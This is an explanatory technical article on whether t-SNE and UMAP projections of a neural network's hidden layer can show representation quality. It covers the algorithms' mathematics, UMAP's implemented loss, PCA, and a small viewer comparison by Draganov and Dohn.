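# Whether t-SNE and UMAP plots of a hidden layer can show which representations are good

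## Hidden-layer plots and what they are taken to show

t-SNE and UMAP are methods for drawing high-dimensional data as a flat scatterplot. Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton published t-SNE in 2008, and UMAP followed in 2018. Both have become standard tools for looking inside trained neural networks. A researcher takes the numbers that one of the network's inner layers produces for some hundreds or thousands of inputs, projects them to two dimensions, colours each point by its class, and checks whether the colours form separate groups. If they do, the usual conclusion is that the network has learned good features. Whether that conclusion holds depends on how the classes lie in the layer itself, on how much of that arrangement survives the projection, and on how well people judge the resulting picture.

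### Layers, activations and representations

A neural network that classifies images, sounds or text passes each input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The first layer receives the input, such as the pixel values of an image, and the last gives a score for each possible class. The layers in between are called hidden layers. The numbers a hidden layer produces for an input are called its activations.

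Webb, Lei and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the Deep Feature Space of a Cell Classification Neural Network*, trained a small network to tell two types of white blood cell apart. Each input image has 78 by 78 pixels and two colour channels, or 12,168 numbers. Convolutional layers, which slide small learned filters across the image, shrink its height and width and add channels, up to 256. Densely connected layers then condense the result into a single column of numbers, which the last layer converts into two probabilities, one per cell type. The network has about 3.5 million adjustable parameters and classified 95% of its test images correctly.

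A layer's activations can be treated as coordinates, so a layer with 50 outputs places each input at a point in a 50-dimensional space. The arrangement of these points is the layer's representation of the data, which many papers call the latent space or the feature space. The arrangement matters because the later layers of a feed-forward network receive only these activations. Two inputs with identical activations must get identical outputs, so later layers cannot separate classes that coincide in a hidden layer. Webb and colleagues accordingly describe the main purpose of the plots as showing how well the network has separated a dataset "prior to actual classification".

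### From a layer to a plot

To make the plot, a researcher chooses a layer, most often the last hidden one, runs a set of inputs through the network, and stores the layer's activations for each input. t-SNE or UMAP then arranges the inputs as points in the plane so that close neighbours in the layer tend to stay close. The researcher then colours the points by class label, which the algorithm did not use.

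*PhotonIDs* (2025), which presents a system for telling real photon detections from detector noise, gives the full procedure for its t-SNE plots. The researchers took the 32 activations just before the output layer for each test example and ran t-SNE on them with a perplexity of 30 (roughly the number of neighbours considered for each point), 1,000 iterations and a fixed random seed. They used the same settings for four versions of the network that received different inputs. Papers rarely give this much detail. In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) reviewed 136 papers and found that nearly all omitted the settings and the choice of seed.

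### Measures of a layer and of a plot

Five measures recur in this literature.

- Network accuracy is the share of test inputs that the whole network, including its later layers, classifies correctly.
- A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train on one layer's activations while the network itself stays fixed. Its accuracy shows how well a weighted sum of the activations can pick out a property such as the class.
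- k-nearest-neighbour accuracy is the share of points whose class a vote of their k closest points predicts correctly.
- Neighbourhood hit is the average share of a point's k nearest neighbours in a projection that have its class. If six of a point's ten neighbours share its class, the vote counts as fully correct, while the neighbourhood hit for that point is 0.6.
- The silhouette score compares distances within groups with distances to the nearest other group. For one point, with a as its mean distance to its own group and b as its mean distance to the nearest other group, the score is (b − a) / max(a, b). The average over all points lies between −1 and 1, and a value near 0 means that the groups overlap.

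Details of the procedure affect the results. *Self-Supervised Learning with a Multi-Task Latent Space Objective* (2026), for example, found neighbours by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths, and reported the better of its results with k = 10 and k = 20 neighbours. Its linear probe needed 100 passes through the training data.

Nearest-neighbour accuracy and the silhouette score can be computed on either the layer or its projection, and the results may differ. *PhotonIDs* reports silhouette scores computed on the two-dimensional plot. Two versions of the network scored about 0.00, and a version with calibrated position data scored about 0.34. The paper concludes from the low scores that the poorer inputs did not give the network's latent space a "discriminative geometry", but scores computed on the plot may not hold for the 32-dimensional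 layer itself.

### What "good" can mean

When researchers call a representation good, they may mean that the network's own later layers classify well from it, that a linear probe does, that nearest neighbours share a class, or that the representation transfers to new tasks. *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification* (2024) points out that quality varies with the task. Some tasks need activations that stay the same when an image changes in certain ways, while others need activations that preserve fine detail.

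For the last hidden layer, network accuracy and probe accuracy measure almost the same thing, because the output layer is usually a linear classifier. For earlier layers they can differ, since the several non-linear layers that follow may still separate classes that no linear probe could. Nearest-neighbour accuracy depends more on local structure, so a class split into many small, pure clumps scores well even if no single boundary separates it from the rest.

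The measures often agree. In *Less Is More* (2026), a comparison of ways to select satellite images for training, nearest-neighbour and linear-probe results largely agreed. But the size of a difference can depend heavily on the measure. In *Prototypical Contrastive Learning of Unsupervised Representations*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2020) compared their training method, PCL, with an earlier one, MoCo, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. PCL led by less than one percentage point with a linear probe (61.5% against 60.6%), but by more than seven with nearest neighbours (54.5% against 47.1%).

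An open conflict between two meanings of "good" appears in Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* They trained image classifiers with nine different loss functions, the formulas that training tries to minimise, and ran eight networks for each. They then froze the networks and tested the last hidden layer on eight other image collections. These are their results for three of the loss functions, with a collection of car photographs as the new task:

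| Loss function | ImageNet accuracy | Cars, linear probe | Cars, nearest neighbours | Cars, whole network retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 77.0% | 60.3% | 28.9% | 91.3% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 54.8% | 27.3% | 91.2% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 36.7% | 19.0% | 91.3% |

Cars are an extreme case. On pet breeds, the probe's accuracy fell only from 92.0% with softmax to 91.1% with cosine softmax. But accuracy fell on most of the collections, and Kornblith and colleagues traced the drop to class separation in the layer. Every loss function that beat softmax on ImageNet also pushed the classes further apart in the last hidden layer, apparently by reducing the variation within each class. A later user needs that variation to tell one car model from another. Networks with wider class separation were therefore better at the original task but worse starting points for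 new ones, so even a perfectly faithful plot could not show whether a representation is good unless the intended task is specified.

### The practice

*Relating tSNE and UMAP to Classical Dimensionality Reduction* (Draganov and Dohn, 2024) lists 45 papers that project a network's hidden layer with t-SNE or UMAP and use the plot to check that the network is extracting the right features. Judging by the titles, about a third concern contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar activations to related inputs and different ones to unrelated inputs. About another third concern domain adaptation and related problems, where a network trained on one kind of data has to work on another. Five deal with active learning, which means choosing the examples a person should label next, and three with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a classifier.

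Draganov and Dohn also describe the reasoning behind these plots, which they call the "prevailing intuition". If a network has learned different representations for two samples, the samples should be at different places in the latent space, and a viewer should be able to study that separation in the plot. They dispute this, using a small comparison in which colleagues often failed to pick out the weakest of four networks. Their list of examples shows that the practice exists across many areas, but not how common it is. Jeon and colleagues searched more systematically, within visual analytics. They found t-SNE in 75 of their 136 papers and UMAP in 31, and more than 40% of the papers gave no reason for their choice of method. They report that researchers explaining a supervised model commonly use projections to judge how distinct the colour-coded classes are.

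The PCL paper is one of the 45. Li and colleagues plotted ImageNet training images from 40 classes and observed that PCL "forms more separated clusters" than MoCo. The plot is a minor part of the evidence for PCL, which comes mainly from the probe and nearest-neighbour results above and from tests of object detection and learning with few labels.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses t-SNE to plot layer 25 activations from LLaMA-3-8B for correct and false answers. Some of the false answers draw on a strong but misleading association, such as the claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, where he made his career. Others have no such basis in what the model associates with the subject. In the plot, the baseless answers form "a distinct cluster", while the association-driven ones largely overlap with correct answers. Cheang and colleagues inferred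 that the model's internal states reflect whether it is recalling knowledge but carry little information about whether the answer is true.

Other measurements again agree with the plot. Probes on the final layer distinguished baseless answers from correct ones with a score of 0.93, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For association-driven answers, the score was 0.69. That is poor but clearly better than guessing, so activations can differ in a usable way even when their colours mix in a plot.

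### Three claims of rising strength

The weakest claim that such a plot could support is that the layer has some class structure. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives a typical example, in which each photograph of a cat or car produces 16 activations. The two classes are scattered together in the t-SNE plot before training and form two visible clumps after it, which the book treats as evidence that training "reshaped the whole feature space". In the projection, about 62% of points had a nearest neighbour of their own class before training, and 78% did after. If the classes are equally common, chance would give about 50%, so the untrained network's plot already had some class structure despite looking shapeless. After training, more than a fifth of the points still had a nearest neighbour from the wrong class. The claim that the layer has class structure would fail if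 a projection could produce separate groups that the layer does not have.

A stronger claim is that plots can rank layers or networks, with the cleaner plot indicating the better one. Webb and colleagues used UMAP to compare every layer of their cell classifier. They saw high class separation from the seventh layer onwards and suggested that some of the layers after it were redundant. More often, researchers compare a new model with an old one. *Physics-Aware Complex-Valued State Space Model with Scattering-Prior Feature Modulation* (2026), a paper on classifying land cover from radar images, takes overlapping colours in the baseline's plot as evidence of "limited discriminative power" and the new model's tighter groups as evidence of greater power.

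Wurst, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty Detection and Analysis of Traffic Scenario Infrastructures in the Latent Space*, report both plots and test scores, so such a ranking can be compared with numbers. They trained several networks on images of road layouts and used UMAP to assess the quality of each latent space. Three networks grouped the road types clearly, and they judged these "equally well suited". In a separate test, which used the activations to detect unfamiliar road layouts, the three scored between 0.954 and 0.956, where 1 is perfect. A network whose plot looked less separable scored 0.784, and one that confused highways with other multi-lane roads scored 0.920. In these cases the plots and the scores agree. But Wurst and colleagues also found it hard to tell apart the plots of two versions of one network, with and without a component that reconstructs the input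 image, and those two scored 0.954 and 0.892. That difference is larger than the one between the top three networks and the network that scored 0.920, which was visible in the plots.

The strongest claim is that a single plot, without another for comparison, shows how good a layer is. This requires a fixed scale for judging a layer's quality from the look of its plot. *MS-SSE-Net* (2026), on detecting damage in buildings and other structures, comes close to making this claim. The engineers used t-SNE to gain insight into "the quality of the learned representations" and took wide gaps between clusters to demonstrate "superior discriminative power". They also plotted an older network for comparison, and found that plot visually similar but with more misclassifications because of overlapping classes. However, a t-SNE plot does not show how the network classified each point, and the network can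 correctly label a point that lies among dots of another colour.

*CoMET* (2025), on a model for recordings of brain activity, appears to support a fixed scale. Across seven datasets, the researchers saw well-separated classes where accuracy was high and overlapping ones where it was low. But they counted a four-class dataset with 62.75% accuracy as well separated and a two-class dataset with 58.78% as overlapping. These accuracies are close, but guessing would give 25% and 50% if the classes were equally common, so the first result is far more impressive. A nine-class dataset with 39.02% accuracy, more than three times the guessing rate, was also among the overlapping ones.

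Some researchers do not grade a layer by its plot alone. *Multimodal Optical Feature Extraction with a Free-Space Photonic Extreme Learning Machine* (2026) describes an optical device that supplies features for a simple classifier. Recordings of spoken digits showed weaker overall class separation than images of handwritten digits, yet the system classified the recordings with high accuracy. The captions to the paper's t-SNE plots describe them as qualitative, to be interpreted alongside measured accuracy, distances and separation.

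## How t-SNE and UMAP turn activations into a picture

Both t-SNE and UMAP identify which inputs are close neighbours in the layer and give every input a starting position in the plane. They then move the points in many small steps, pulling neighbours together and pushing other points apart. In their standard form, both algorithms adjust the positions directly instead of producing a formula that converts activations into plot coordinates, so a point's position depends on all the other points in the plot.

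### Neighbour probabilities in t-SNE

t-SNE, as van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) describe it in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, replaces distances with probabilities. Suppose that input i picks one other input at random as its neighbour, and favours inputs that are close. Write Dᵢⱼ for the distance between the activations of inputs i and j. The probability that i picks j is

p(j|i) = exp(−Dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−Dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

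where the sum runs over all inputs k other than i. The numerator is a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on input i, and σᵢ is its width. These probabilities are known as affinities.

If an input has three others at squared distances 1, 4 and 9, and the width is 1, the Gaussian gives exp(−0.5) = 0.607, exp(−2) = 0.135 and exp(−4.5) = 0.011. Dividing each by their total, 0.753, gives affinities of about 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. The third input is three times as far away as the first, but its affinity is about 55 times smaller. Beyond a few widths the affinities are close to zero, so they carry almost no information about how far apart distant inputs are.

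The researcher sets a single perplexity, and the algorithm searches for the width that gives each input that perplexity. Perplexity is 2 to the power H, where H = −Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i) is the entropy of the input's affinities in bits. An input with its affinity spread evenly over 30 neighbours has a perplexity of 30. In the example, H is about 0.79 and the perplexity about 1.7, because one neighbour holds most of the affinity. A width of 2 would give affinities of 0.49, 0.33 and 0.18 and a perplexity of about 2.8. Van der Maaten and Hinton give 5 to 50 as the typical range.

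The Gaussians are therefore wider for inputs in sparser regions. With a Gaussian of width 2, neighbours at squared distances 4, 16 and 36 have the same affinities as the three neighbours in the example. The overall scale of the activations therefore doesn't affect the affinities. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) show in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that adding a constant to every squared distance doesn't change them either.

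The affinity of i for j usually differs from that of j for i. An isolated input may have its nearest neighbour in a dense group, where that neighbour has many closer companions. t-SNE averages the two values and divides by the number of inputs, n, so that the affinities of all pairs add up to 1:

pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n

This averaging step ensures that isolated inputs influence the result. If every input had the same fixed width, an outlier would have tiny affinities for all other inputs, so its position in the plot would have little effect on the error the algorithm minimizes. After averaging, each input's affinities add up to more than 1/(2n), which is half the average share.

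### Placing the points in the plane

The plot needs affinities of its own. With dᵢⱼ as the distance between two points in the plane, t-SNE defines them as

qᵢⱼ = (1 + dᵢⱼ²)⁻¹ / Σₖₗ (1 + dₖₗ²)⁻¹

where the sum covers all pairs. The curve 1/(1 + d²) belongs to a Student t-distribution, the "t" in t-SNE. Its tails are much heavier than a Gaussian's: at a distance of 3 it still has a value of 0.1, whereas the Gaussian exp(−d²), which an earlier version of the method used, has fallen to about 0.0001.

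Van der Maaten and Hinton chose heavy tails because a plane has too little room. Doubling the radius multiplies the volume of a ten-dimensional ball by 1,024, but the area of a disc by only 4. An input in a high-dimensional layer can therefore have far more moderately distant neighbours than a plot has room for at the matching distance. If Gaussians measure similarity in both the layer and the plot, those neighbours end up too far out, and each exerts a slight pull. Their combined pull crushes the points into the centre and closes the gaps between natural groups. Van der Maaten and Hinton call this the crowding problem. With a heavy-tailed curve in the plot, points can sit much further out without creating such a pull.

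The three neighbours in the example were at distances of 1, 2 and 3 in the layer. If the nearest is placed at a distance of 1 in the plane, the other two would have to be at about 2.8 and 10.4 to keep its affinity 4.5 times that of the second and 55 times that of the third. A real plot cannot match all affinities exactly, since many other points also affect each position, but it still tends to keep small distances small and stretch moderate ones.

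A loss function measures how badly the two sets of affinities disagree. t-SNE uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

C = Σᵢⱼ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

which is zero when every q equals its p. It treats the two possible errors very differently. A pair with p = 0.01 and q = 0.001, meaning neighbours that the plot has torn apart, adds about 0.023 to the sum. A pair with p = 0.001 and q = 0.01, meaning more distant inputs that the plot has put side by side, contributes about −0.002. The second error costs something only indirectly: the q values must add up to 1, so an excess for one pair leaves too little for others. Van der Maaten and Hinton accordingly describe the cost of separating neighbours as large and the cost of bringing strangers together as small.

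To reduce the loss, t-SNE uses gradient descent, which repeatedly moves every point a little in the direction that lowers C fastest. For a point at position yᵢ the gradient is

∂C/∂yᵢ = 4 Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ − qᵢⱼ)(yᵢ − yⱼ)(1 + dᵢⱼ²)⁻¹

and the point moves against it. Each pair of points behaves as if joined by a spring. If p is larger than q, the two are too far apart in the plot and the spring pulls; if p is smaller, it pushes.

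In the original experiments, the points started in a tiny random cloud and moved for 1,000 steps. For the first 50 steps, van der Maaten and Hinton multiplied every p by 4, which they call early exaggeration. The q values still add up to 1, so almost all of them are too small to match the enlarged p values, and attraction dominates. Neighbours gather in tight clumps with empty space between them, which lets whole clumps move past each other to better positions. After those 50 steps, the algorithm returns to the original p values. The loss has many local minima, so different random starts can give different plots, although van der Maaten and Hinton found that the quality varied little between runs.

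### UMAP's neighbour graph

McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, derive their method from topology, but they also describe it in simpler terms, as building a weighted graph and then drawing it. For each input, the algorithm finds the k nearest neighbours (15 by default) and creates a link to each of them with the weight

w(i→j) = exp(−(Dᵢⱼ − ρᵢ) / σᵢ)

Here ρᵢ is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour, so the nearest neighbour gets a weight of 1. The algorithm sets σᵢ so that the k weights add up to log₂ k. Inputs outside the k nearest get no link. With k = 3 and neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 3, as in the t-SNE example, the weights are 1, 0.41 and 0.17, which add up to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58.

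UMAP then merges the two directions of each link:

wᵢⱼ = w(i→j) + w(j→i) − w(i→j) · w(j→i)

If we read the two weights as probabilities, the merged weight is the chance that at least one of the two links exists, so a link in one direction is enough to connect two inputs. For example, weights of 0.6 and 0.3 merge into 0.72.

In the plane, the similarity of two points is sᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + a·dᵢⱼ²ᵇ), where a and b depend on a setting for how tightly points may pack. With a = b = 1 this is the same curve as in t-SNE. The loss that McInnes and colleagues state is a cross-entropy,

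L = −Σᵢⱼ [wᵢⱼ log sᵢⱼ + (1 − wᵢⱼ) log(1 − sᵢⱼ)]

The first term pulls linked points together, and the second pushes apart points with a weak link or none. A plot of 10,000 inputs has about 50 million pairs, almost all of the second kind. That is too many to process at every step, so UMAP samples them. It selects each link with a probability equal to its weight and pulls the two ends together. After each pull, it picks random points, five by default, and pushes one end of the link away from them. UMAP usually starts from a rough layout computed from the graph rather than from random positions.

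### Why the implemented algorithm departs from the stated loss

The sampling was meant only as a shortcut, but it changes the result. Damrich and Hamprecht (2021), in *On UMAP's true loss function*, worked out the average effect of all the pulls and pushes. The attraction has exactly the strength that the stated loss prescribes. The repulsion between two points should have the weight 1 − wᵢⱼ, which is 1 for nearly every pair. In the implemented algorithm its average weight is instead

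rᵢⱼ = (Wᵢ + Wⱼ) m / 2n

where Wᵢ is the total weight of i's links and m is the number of random points per pull. (Strictly, the formula holds for a version in which the random points move as well, which Damrich and Hamprecht found to give qualitatively similar plots.) With 15 neighbours, Wᵢ is close to log₂ 15, or 3.9. For 10,000 inputs and m = 5, the repulsion weight comes to about 0.002, some 500 times less than the stated loss requires. The gap widens as the dataset grows, because each point makes about the same number of pushes per round however many other points there are.

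Such weak repulsion erases most of the information in the link weights, so the plot reflects which points are neighbours but hardly at all how close they are. The loss for a pair with link weight wᵢⱼ and repulsion weight rᵢⱼ is lowest when its similarity in the plane equals wᵢⱼ / (wᵢⱼ + rᵢⱼ). With a repulsion weight of 0.002, this target is 0.998, 0.995 and 0.988 for links of weight 1, 0.41 and 0.17, and 0 for a pair without a link.

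Damrich and Hamprecht tested this on gene-activity data from cells of the roundworm *C. elegans*. The repulsion weight averaged 0.9999 in the stated loss but never exceeded 0.0043 in the implemented algorithm. They then inverted the link weights, so that the most distant of an input's 30 neighbours got the strongest link and the nearest got the weakest. The plot looked much the same, if anything slightly better.

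A second test used 1,000 points spread evenly over a flat, two-dimensional ring. Damrich and Hamprecht started UMAP from the original positions, so the best outcome would have been no change, but UMAP squeezed the band almost to a line. The stated loss for this result was 70,235, worse than the 62,959 for a layout in which all points lie infinitely far apart. Earlier researchers who minimised a close approximation of the stated loss had seen their points fly apart. As Damrich and Hamprecht suggest, the weakened repulsion may well make UMAP's plots usable, but it also makes groups thinner and tighter than they are in the data. A UMAP plot is therefore a poor guide to the variation within a class, which Kornblith and colleagues found valuable for new tasks.

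The balance of attraction and repulsion also explains why UMAP plots tend to have tighter groups than t-SNE plots. *From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning* (Damrich, Böhm and colleagues, 2022) reports that replacing t-SNE's affinities or UMAP's link weights with a yes-or-no neighbour graph barely changes either method's plots. The methods differ mainly in the total that the similarities 1/(1 + d²) of all pairs should reach. In t-SNE this total adjusts itself and typically ends up between 50n and 100n. UMAP behaves roughly as if the total were fixed at n(n − 1)/2m, which is about 7,000n for the 70,000 handwritten digits in MNIST with m = 5. Neighbours have to move much closer together to approach such a large total.

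Damrich and colleagues made this number adjustable and plotted the same digits at a series of values. At very low values the groups overlapped. As the value rose, they became compact and clearly separated, then began to merge. So if a UMAP plot of one network looks tidier than a t-SNE plot of another, the difference may come entirely from the plotting methods.

### What PCA guarantees

Principal component analysis (PCA), a much older method, finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and uses the two as the axes of the plot. Each axis is a fixed weighted sum of the layer's activations, whereas McInnes and colleagues acknowledge that the axes of a UMAP plot have "no specific meaning".

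With PCA, we can calculate exactly how much of the data's variance a two-dimensional plot shows. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the successive principal directions, the plot shows (λ₁ + λ₂) / Σλ of the total, and no other linear projection to two dimensions shows more. In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) computed this share for 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, each converted by a language model into a list of 768 numbers. It was 6.6%, so the plot leaves out over 93% of the variance. For a collection of mouse brain cells, the share was 49.1%.

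PCA also flattens the data without stretching them, so any two points are at least as far apart in the layer as they are in the plot. If a straight line separates two classes in the plot, a linear classifier could separate the same inputs in the layer. Neither statement holds for t-SNE or UMAP, where a gap can be wider than any in the data.

Overlap in a PCA plot is only weak evidence that classes overlap in the layer itself. In a plot of 3,450 human genotypes by de Bodt and colleagues, one group of people overlapped with others in the first two components but was separate in the third. PCA selects directions by variance alone, and the features that distinguish the classes may vary much less than the layer's other features.

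This weakness helps explain why researchers use t-SNE and UMAP. In the PCA plot, the Wikipedia paragraphs formed a fuzzy cloud, while in the t-SNE and UMAP plots they formed groups that matched topics such as video games and mathematics. Across four datasets, de Bodt and colleagues found that t-SNE kept more nearest neighbours together than the other methods did, while PCA and another distance-based method best preserved the overall pattern of distances. UMAP can also miss structure that PCA captures. When Draganov and Dohn added a line of points sticking out of a flat sheet, the PCA plot changed but the UMAP plot barely did.

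### What class labels do

None of the formulas above use class labels, so when a t-SNE plot of handwritten digits shows ten separate groups, the algorithm has produced them from the pixel values alone.

The groups therefore follow similarity in the data, whether or not it matches the classes. In van der Maaten and Hinton's t-SNE plot of 400 photographs of 40 people, some people's ten pictures fell into two clusters, usually because the person had turned their head, changed their expression or put on glasses in some of the pictures. Readers could tell from the colours that both clusters belonged to one person.

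When a classifier is trained, however, the labels shape the activations that the projection later displays. This matters most when a researcher plots training inputs, because a network can learn to separate examples it has memorised without separating new ones equally well.

A projection can separate classes slightly better than the data it was made from, even when it is made without labels. Van der Maaten and Hinton classified digits by their single nearest neighbour and found an error rate of 5.75% with the original 784 pixel values and 5.13% with the two coordinates of a t-SNE plot. Some of the gain may come from the variant of t-SNE they used, which plots 6,000 digits but uses all 60,000 to compute the affinities.

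De Bodt and colleagues describe several supervised variants, including versions of neighbour-based methods, that use the labels to find a layout with high class separation. The method itself produces some of the separation between colours in such a plot, so the plot is weaker evidence about the layer than the same picture from standard t-SNE or UMAP.

### What nearness in the plane permits one to infer

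Both algorithms try to keep neighbours together, so two points that are close in the plot probably have similar activations or are connected by a chain of neighbours. However, some points end up next to others they do not resemble, because t-SNE's loss penalizes placing dissimilar points together only lightly, and a plane cannot preserve all the neighbour relations of a high-dimensional layer.

In a UMAP plot, distances within a clump are also a poor guide to which inputs are closer together in the layer, because UMAP sets almost the same target closeness for an input's nearest neighbour and its fifteenth nearest. Distances between clumps are even less informative. De Bodt and colleagues warn that distances between clumps in t-SNE and UMAP plots do not indicate distances in the original space, and they advise leaving out the axis ticks, which suggest that a reader could measure those distances.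 If a network's "cat" clump lies beside "dog" and far from "lorry", the plot alone does not establish that the network represents cats as more like dogs than lorries.

Which inputs count as neighbours also depends on the sample size. Fifteen neighbours are 3% of the inputs in a plot of 500 but 0.03% in a plot of 50,000. The larger plot draws on much finer distinctions in the same layer, so researchers who project different numbers of inputs are examining somewhat different properties of that layer.

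### UMAP as a form of locally linear embedding

Draganov and Dohn tried to link a UMAP plot more firmly to its input by finding an older, better understood method that gives the same plots. They settled on a variant of locally linear embedding, a method that Sam Roweis and Lawrence Saul published in 2000.

The original version has two steps. First it describes each input xᵢ as a weighted sum of its k nearest neighbours, with the weights cᵢⱼ that minimise

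Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − Σⱼ cᵢⱼxⱼ‖²

under the condition that each input's weights add up to 1. An input exactly halfway between its two neighbours gets a weight of one half for each. The second step keeps these weights and looks for positions yᵢ in the plane that minimise the same expression with y in place of x. Each point should then sit among its neighbours in the plot much as it does in the data. A condition on the spread of the points stops them from all collapsing onto one spot.

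Draganov and Dohn replaced the plain geometry in both steps with kernels, which are functions that convert a pair of points into a similarity. They used an exponential kernel for the input and the familiar curve Kᵢⱼ = 1/(1 + dᵢⱼ²) for the plane, hence the name double-kernel locally linear embedding. The second step now minimises

Tr(MK) + (1/n) Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ

where K is the table of similarities in the plane, M = (I − C)ᵀ(I − C) is a matrix built from the table C of weights cᵢⱼ, I is the identity matrix, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries. The first term is small when the neighbours reproduce each point well, and the second penalises points for crowding together.

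The gradient of this expression again consists of attraction and repulsion. Two points attract each other in proportion to cᵢⱼ + cⱼᵢ, which is zero unless one is a neighbour of the other. They repel each other in proportion to vᵢⱼ + 1/n, where vᵢⱼ = Σₖ cₖᵢcₖⱼ depends on whether both help to describe the same other inputs. So attraction acts only between neighbours, while the 1/n repulsion, which acts between all pairs, weakens as the dataset grows. Damrich and Hamprecht had found a similar pattern in UMAP as implemented.

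Draganov and Dohn found support for the resemblance in experiments on eight datasets, including handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, brain cells and measurements of wheat seeds. They minimised the double-kernel loss by ordinary gradient descent, without UMAP's sampling, and judged the plots indistinguishable from UMAP's by eye and by nearest-neighbour accuracy. The two methods also preserved neighbours at almost identical rates. When they ran UMAP itself, the double-kernel loss fell even faster than when they minimised it directly. The match is fairly specific. A double-kernel version of PCA gave more spread-out plots when Draganov and Dohn included all pairs, and they could not reproduce t-SNE in the same framework.

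This evidence has limits. Both methods used 15 neighbours and started from the same kind of initial layout, which may explain part of the similarity. The samples had at most 1,000 points, far fewer than many published plots, and none of the eight datasets consisted of hidden-layer activations.

From these results, Draganov and Dohn conjectured that, with high probability, the double-kernel loss of a UMAP plot is at most some constant α times the lowest loss that any plot of the same data could reach. If so, they argue, two points that are close in a UMAP plot must have strongly overlapping neighbourhoods in the input, as measured by the kernels. They did not prove the conjecture or give a value for α. If α were large, even a poor layout would satisfy the bound. The loss is also a sum over the whole dataset, so even if the total were low, some pairs of points could be close in the plot without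 sharing any neighbours in the layer.

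## The comparison in which viewers often missed the weaker network

Draganov and Dohn checked whether people can recognise a weak network from its plots. They trained VGG11, a widely used image classifier, on the MNIST digits with a low learning rate, so each training step changed the network only slightly. At four points during training, they plotted the activations of the last convolutional layer with both UMAP and t-SNE. The figure in their appendix has a column for each point, with the UMAP plot above the t-SNE plot. The network's accuracy was 72% in one column and above 90% in the other three.

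They argue that if the usual reasoning about such plots held, it should be easy to see which column belongs to the worst representation. They showed the figure to "various coworkers" in their department, and about half picked the right column. The caption deliberately leaves out the answer, so readers can guess but cannot check their guess.

At 72% accuracy, the network misclassified at least 2.8 times as many digits as at the other three points. Researchers often use plots to compare methods whose performance differs much less, such as PCL and MoCo.

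### What a 50% success rate means

Guessing at random among four columns would be right 25% of the time, so a 50% success rate suggests that the plots carried some information about accuracy. Viewers would reach that rate if a third of them could see the difference and the rest guessed (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/2), or if all of them could rule out two columns and guessed between the other two. In both cases, half of the viewers would name a network with more than 90% accuracy as the worst of the four.

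Papers more often compare two plots, where guessing is right half the time. A standard way to convert a score on four options to a score on two assumes that the viewer's impression of each option's quality includes some random error, and that the viewer picks the one that seems worst. If the errors are normally distributed and equally large, 50% correct among four options corresponds to a little over 70% correct between two. By this estimate, a reader who relied on the plots would prefer the wrong network in more than a quarter of two-plot comparisons, even when the networks' accuracies differed by 18 points or more.

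These calculations use the reported rate as given, but Draganov and Dohn do not say how many coworkers they asked. The table shows results for different numbers of viewers, assuming exactly half answered correctly. The third column gives the probability that random guessing would produce at least that many correct answers, and the last gives the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate.

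| Viewers | Correct answers | Probability under guessing | Plausible success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.26 | 7–93% |
| 10 | 5 | 0.08 | 19–81% |
| 20 | 10 | 0.014 | 27–73% |
| 40 | 20 | 0.0006 | 34–66% |

At the usual threshold of 0.05, the result would not rule out guessing if there were ten viewers. It would also be consistent with a true success rate of 80%, which would make the plots a fairly useful guide. With twenty viewers, both guessing and a true success rate much above 70% would be unlikely explanations.

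Everyone looked at the same four columns, which creates another uncertainty that more viewers would not remove. The probabilities in the table treat each answer as independent, but people's impressions of the same picture tend to agree. Suppose one column looks untidy for reasons unrelated to accuracy, and half of the viewers pick it. The chance that this column is the weak one is still one in four, however many people looked. If the votes split evenly between two columns, the chance that one of them is the weak one rises to one in two. Researchers would have to show people many sets of plots from different networks to find out whether plots generally carry information about accuracy. This one set may also have been unusually hard.

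### One figure, one department

The test covers one dataset, one architecture and one training run. MNIST is also easy, since t-SNE produces ten groups of digits from the raw pixels alone. A plot of an MNIST network can therefore look well separated even if the network has learned very little. On a harder dataset, a weak network might be easier to spot.

Draganov and Dohn recruited their viewers informally, which could have shifted the result in either direction. Colleagues who work with such plots may read them better than most people, but those who know of the researchers' doubts may suspect a trick and avoid the column that looks worst. The order of the columns could also matter, and the researchers do not explain how they chose it. Accuracy usually rises during training, so a viewer who assumed the columns were in chronological order could have picked the first one without looking at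 the points. Because each column contained both a UMAP and a t-SNE plot, the result does not show whether one method was harder to judge.

These limits matter less if the aim is only to refute the idea that a plot always shows when a network is weak. One counterexample is enough for that, and Draganov and Dohn present their figure as one. But a figure chosen as a counterexample gives almost no information about how often plots mislead.

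### What larger viewer studies measured

No known study has replicated this comparison or asked people to rank networks or layers by their projections on a larger scale. Research on how people read such plots is scarce. De Bodt and colleagues cite only a few studies, one of which found that people tend to ignore what the methods optimise and use them as black boxes.

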